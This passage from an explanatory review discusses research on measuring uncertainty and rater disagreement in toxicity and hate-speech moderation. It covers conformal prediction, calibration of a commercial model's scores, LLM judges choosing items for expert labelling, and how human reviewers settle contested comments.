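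Both outputs then go through conformal prediction, which uses a separate set of labelled examples to turn a prediction into a set or range that contains the true answer with a chosen frequency, here 90%. Suppose the network gave the correct label a probability of at least 0.35 on 90% of those examples. For a new comment, the method keeps every label with a probability of at least 0.35. A score of 0.8 for "toxic" leaves only that label, but a score between 0.35 and 0.65 leaves both, so the comment goes to a moderator. A comment also goes to a moderator if the top of its range for disagreement is above a threshold the moderators choose.

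The study used only the comments in Civil Comments that had at least ten raters, which left about 316,000 for training and 39,000 for testing. This filter raised the share of toxic comments from 7.9% in the full dataset to 38.5%.

Adding the disagreement output improved the toxicity classifier slightly. Its F1 score, which balances missed harm against false alarms, rose from 71.6 to at most 72.5. Among comments whose set contained both labels, the share the classifier would have misclassified rose from 40.8% to at most 42.0%.

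The disagreement estimates were imprecise. With the simplest method, the 90% range covered about 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1. When Villate-Castillo and colleagues set the threshold to catch 85% of the contested comments, they also flagged 56% of the others. A variant that sorted disagreement into 20 bins caught 95% of the contested comments and flagged 43% of the others, but its ranges contained the true value 79% of the time instead of the intended 90%.

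Conformal prediction adds less here than its guarantee might suggest. The simplest method adds the same amount to every disagreement prediction, which is equivalent to lowering the threshold and doesn't change which comments look most contested. For toxicity, having both labels in the set only means that the score is near 0.5, which again reflects total uncertainty. The guarantee is also an average over comments like those in the calibration set, so a classifier can meet a 90% target while getting every coded insult wrong, as long as coded insults are rare.

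### Why disagreement and cost need different signals

Yadav tested whether automatic decisions have the worst consequences on the comments that people disagree about. The audit covered a commercial model that answers yes-or-no questions with probabilities and charges about $0.000025 per comment. It used 142,658 Civil Comments items from a random sample and a larger sample weighted towards contested comments.

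The model answered ten questions about each comment. One was whether the comment was toxic, six were about specific kinds of toxicity, such as threats and insults, and three were about sarcasm, coded language and whether the comment targeted a person. Yadav then compared two signals. The first was the model's confidence, measured by how close its toxicity score was to 0.5. The second, which Yadav calls spread, was the average entropy of the six answers about kinds of toxicity.

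Neither signal is strictly an estimate of epistemic or aleatoric uncertainty. The spread is highest when all six answers are 0.5 and zero when three are 0 and three are 1, so despite its name, it doesn't measure how much the answers differ. Yadav describes it as closer to aleatoric uncertainty.

The task was to find the quarter of comments that raters disagreed on most. The model's own confidence had an AUROC of 0.457, slightly worse than guessing, while the spread reached 0.750. The confidence of a simple word-based classifier trained on the same data reached 0.70.

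The model's confidence failed because its toxicity scores were much too high. On average, only 49% of raters had called a comment toxic when the model scored it 0.97. The insult about "a functioning brain" from the first section scored 0.96, although raters were divided. Recalibrating the scores might have been a simpler remedy than asking more questions, since many contested comments scored near 1.

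The choice of questions mattered too. The average entropy of the three answers about sarcasm, coded language and targets had an AUROC of only 0.52. All 20 sets of three drawn from the other six questions did better, with an average AUROC of 0.724, so the number of questions doesn't explain the low score.

The ranking of the two signals reversed when the aim was low cost. Yadav averaged the cost over different shares of comments sent to review, using the earlier costs of 5, 1 and 0.5.

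| Which comments go to review first | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Best possible order, using the raters' votes | 0.417 |
| Original score nearest 0.5 | 0.504 |
| Recalibrated score nearest 1/6 | 0.504 |
| Highest expected cost of acting automatically | 0.505 |
| Highest spread across sub-questions | 0.542 |
| Random | 0.546 |
| Recalibrated score nearest 0.5 | 0.554 |

The model's original confidence scores worked well for choosing comments to review, but by coincidence. An original score of 0.5 corresponded to a recalibrated probability of 0.24, close to the threshold of 1/6, so reviewers got the comments near the threshold, where automatic mistakes are most harmful. After recalibration, the comments near 0.5 were the contested ones, and reviewing them first was worse than choosing at random.

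Yadav repeated the test with 15 combinations of costs. Confidence performed better in all 12 where missed harm cost at least three times as much as wrongful removal, and the spread performed better in the three where it cost twice as much. A platform with calibrated probabilities can calculate the expected cost directly instead of relying on this coincidence.

The advantage in finding disagreement was less robust. On a balanced set of 435 comments that several systems had scored, the gap between the two signals shrank from 0.293 to 0.045. The table gives AUROCs for that set.

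| Model | Finding toxic comments | Disagreement, own confidence | Disagreement, spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audited model | 0.785 | 0.562 | 0.607 |
| gpt-oss-120b, a general language model | 0.808 | 0.582 | 0.663 |
| Perspective | 0.954 | 0.748 | 0.681 |
| Detoxify, trained on Wikipedia comments | 0.881 | 0.645 | 0.605 |
| Detoxify, trained on Civil Comments | 0.973 | 0.773 | 0.741 |
| HateBERT, trained on Civil Comments | 0.947 | 0.700 | none |

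For specialist toxicity classifiers, confidence was the better sign of disagreement. Three of the four had been trained on Civil Comments, possibly including the test comments, but the version of Detoxify trained on Wikipedia showed the same pattern. A platform with a good specialist classifier may therefore gain nothing from the extra questions.

Yadav also tested five guard models, which are language models trained to detect unsafe content. Their AUROCs for finding toxic comments ranged from 0.574 for Llama Guard 3 to 0.833 for the smaller version of ShieldGemma. Yadav attributes these results to developers training guard models to recognize clear policy violations, not to rank borderline remarks. Each guard model gives only one score per comment, so Yadav had no spread of scores to test.

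The audited model did surprisingly well against 14 much more expensive reasoning models. Its AUROC was 0.829, while theirs ranged from 0.840 to 0.905, and only the best of them scored significantly higher. But the comparison used just 56 comments, too few to detect moderate differences.

The spread barely beat guessing on a hate speech dataset of 7,599 comments from another platform. Yadav repeated the test with a finer measure of disagreement and got the same AUROC of 0.52, so coarse labels are unlikely to be the reason. Yadav attributes the weak result to the change from toxicity to hate speech, which left the six questions poorly matched to what people disagreed about. The poor result for the sarcasm questions fits this explanation, but the platform and the raters had also changed.

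### Choosing texts for experts to label

The expected-cost calculation suggests that the split should help most when a platform is buying labels. *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (Lail, 2026) tested this for language-model judges, which evaluate the outputs of AI systems in place of human experts. Each judge predicts how a group of experts would divide over an item, and the task is to choose which items real experts should label.

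The method treats the judge's prediction as a number of imaginary votes and adds the real votes to them. If a prediction is worth λ votes, the parameters of the resulting Dirichlet distribution are

α_k = λ × (judge's probability for label k) + (expert votes for label k)

A regression fitted to the existing labels sets λ for each item, using features such as the judge's stated confidence and the item's similarity to labelled items. The entropy split of the Dirichlet distribution then gives the epistemic and aleatoric estimates without further calls to the judge.

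Suppose the judge predicts an even split between two labels for each of two items, and each prediction counts as much as five expert labels. One item has no expert labels, and the other has ten, split five to five. Both have a total uncertainty of 0.693 nats, so a ranking by total uncertainty treats them as equal. The epistemic part is 0.090 nats for the unlabelled item and 0.032 for the labelled one. Under squared error, one more label would reduce the expected error about seven times as much for the unlabelled item.

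Lail first tested the method on 500 simulated three-sided dice. The judge, GPT-5.6 Terra, read descriptions of varying detail and predicted the rolls. The epistemic estimate had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the true error and 0.08 with the true randomness of the dice. The aleatoric estimate had a correlation of −0.12 with the error and 0.45 with the randomness. The judge's stated confidence was misleading because it averaged 91 out of 100 when the description gave no information about the die.

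The second test used 3,113 sentence pairs from ChaosNLI, with 100 human labels each. Lail revealed between zero and ten labels per pair, sent a tenth of the pairs for further labelling, and measured how much closer the predictions came to the votes of the remaining annotators.

| Which items get labels first | Error removed |
|---|---|
| Highest epistemic part | 15.0 |
| Fewest labels so far | 14.3 |
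| Random | 8.3 |
| Highest entropy of the judge's prediction | 8.2 |

The epistemic ranking removed 83% more error than the entropy ranking. But choosing the items with the fewest labels worked almost as well, and the difference was well within the noise. The regression had given nearly every prediction the weight of about five votes, so the epistemic estimate mostly reflected how many labels each item already had. Lail had also planned to judge the method by a related score, the expected value of one more label. Ranking by that score reduced error by 12.7, and its lead over entropy was inconclusive.

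### When a total score is enough

Lail's analysis shows that ranking by total uncertainty is nearly as good as ranking by the epistemic part when every item has the same amount of evidence behind it, counting both the judge's imaginary votes and the real ones. In simulations, the total score lost nothing when the evidence was equal, but it lost about 35 percentage points of the achievable error reduction when only the number of existing labels varied.

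On a live platform, almost every new comment has no votes, so label counts can't separate A from B. The system can then separate them only if it can detect which comments are unfamiliar, a part of the method that could not be tested on ChaosNLI. Lail's simulations suggest that this could matter a great deal, because the epistemic ranking kept a 50-point lead even when contested items tended to be the unfamiliar ones. But those simulations followed the method's own assumptions. The closest real evidence for toxicity comes from Vazhentsev and colleagues' tests, where distance scores did not reliably beat plain confidence.

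Separating the two kinds of uncertainty is more promising for deciding which comments in a partly labelled backlog need more votes. Some items in Civil Comments have three votes and others have thousands, and a platform that ranked them by total uncertainty would waste votes on comments where it already knows how annotators disagree. Even there, any epistemic score should have to outperform a simple count of votes. A high epistemic score can also favor the wrong texts, as it did when Inoshita and Ueno's active learning filled its training set with rare emotions.

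A total uncertainty score is usually enough if the platform only chooses between acting automatically and asking a person, and Peale and colleagues' routing test also suggests this. The case for separating the two kinds of uncertainty is stronger when A and B would go to different people, one to label a term and the other to set a rule.

### What a reviewer can settle

Wawer and Chudziak (2026), in *Knowing When to Escalate*, looked for signs of this difference in the reasons that language models give. They had one model judge each post five times, with prompts that stressed harm, context, community norms, free expression or the law, and measured how similar its explanations were. If the explanations are similar but the verdicts differ, the model has read the post the same way each time but weighed it differently, as one might expect for comment B. If the explanations differ too, the readings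 may conflict, and more context or knowledge might resolve the conflict.

The test used 1,000 posts from the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, and verdicts counted as agreeing when at least four of the five matched. Disagreement among human raters is scored from 0 to 1.

| Explanations | Verdicts | Posts | Average disagreement among raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | Differ | 127 | 0.81 |
| Different | Differ | 635 | 0.73 |
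| Similar | Agree | 41 | 0.59 |
| Different | Agree | 197 | 0.34 |

The four categories had an AUROC of 0.72 for finding the quarter of posts that people disagreed on most, compared with 0.66 for the entropy of the five verdicts. The advantage disappeared when all five prompts were the same. However, the verdicts differed on 76% of the posts, far too many to send to people, and people disagreed about equally on the two kinds of posts with differing verdicts.

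Wawer and Chudziak acknowledge that the categories can't identify why verdicts differ. One post in the group with similar explanations began "These people have completely lost touch with reality". The verdicts may have differed because protecting a group conflicts with protecting political speech, or because it was unclear who "these people" were. All five judgments also came from one model, so they share its gaps in knowledge.

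A reviewer who knows the term in comment A can establish that informed raters would flag the comment. Another informed person can check that answer, and the platform can use it to label every comment that contains the same term.

A reviewer can confirm from the conversation that comment B is sarcastic, but no further information will settle how to label it, so the reviewer has to make a judgment. Yadav therefore treats review as a transfer of authority, "not necessarily the recovery of an objective truth". Simulations like Kivlichan and colleagues' obscure the difference between finding a fact and making a judgment, because they assign B a correct label and count the moderator's answer as a corrected error.

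Unlike decisions about A, individual decisions about B will also be inconsistent. If half of the reviewers would remove a jab like B and each comment goes to one reviewer at random, the platform will treat two identical jabs differently half of the time. Adding more reviewers per comment would reduce this inconsistency only slowly, because two panels could still reach opposite decisions. A written rule on sarcasm, which the platform would have to write only once, would remove most of it.
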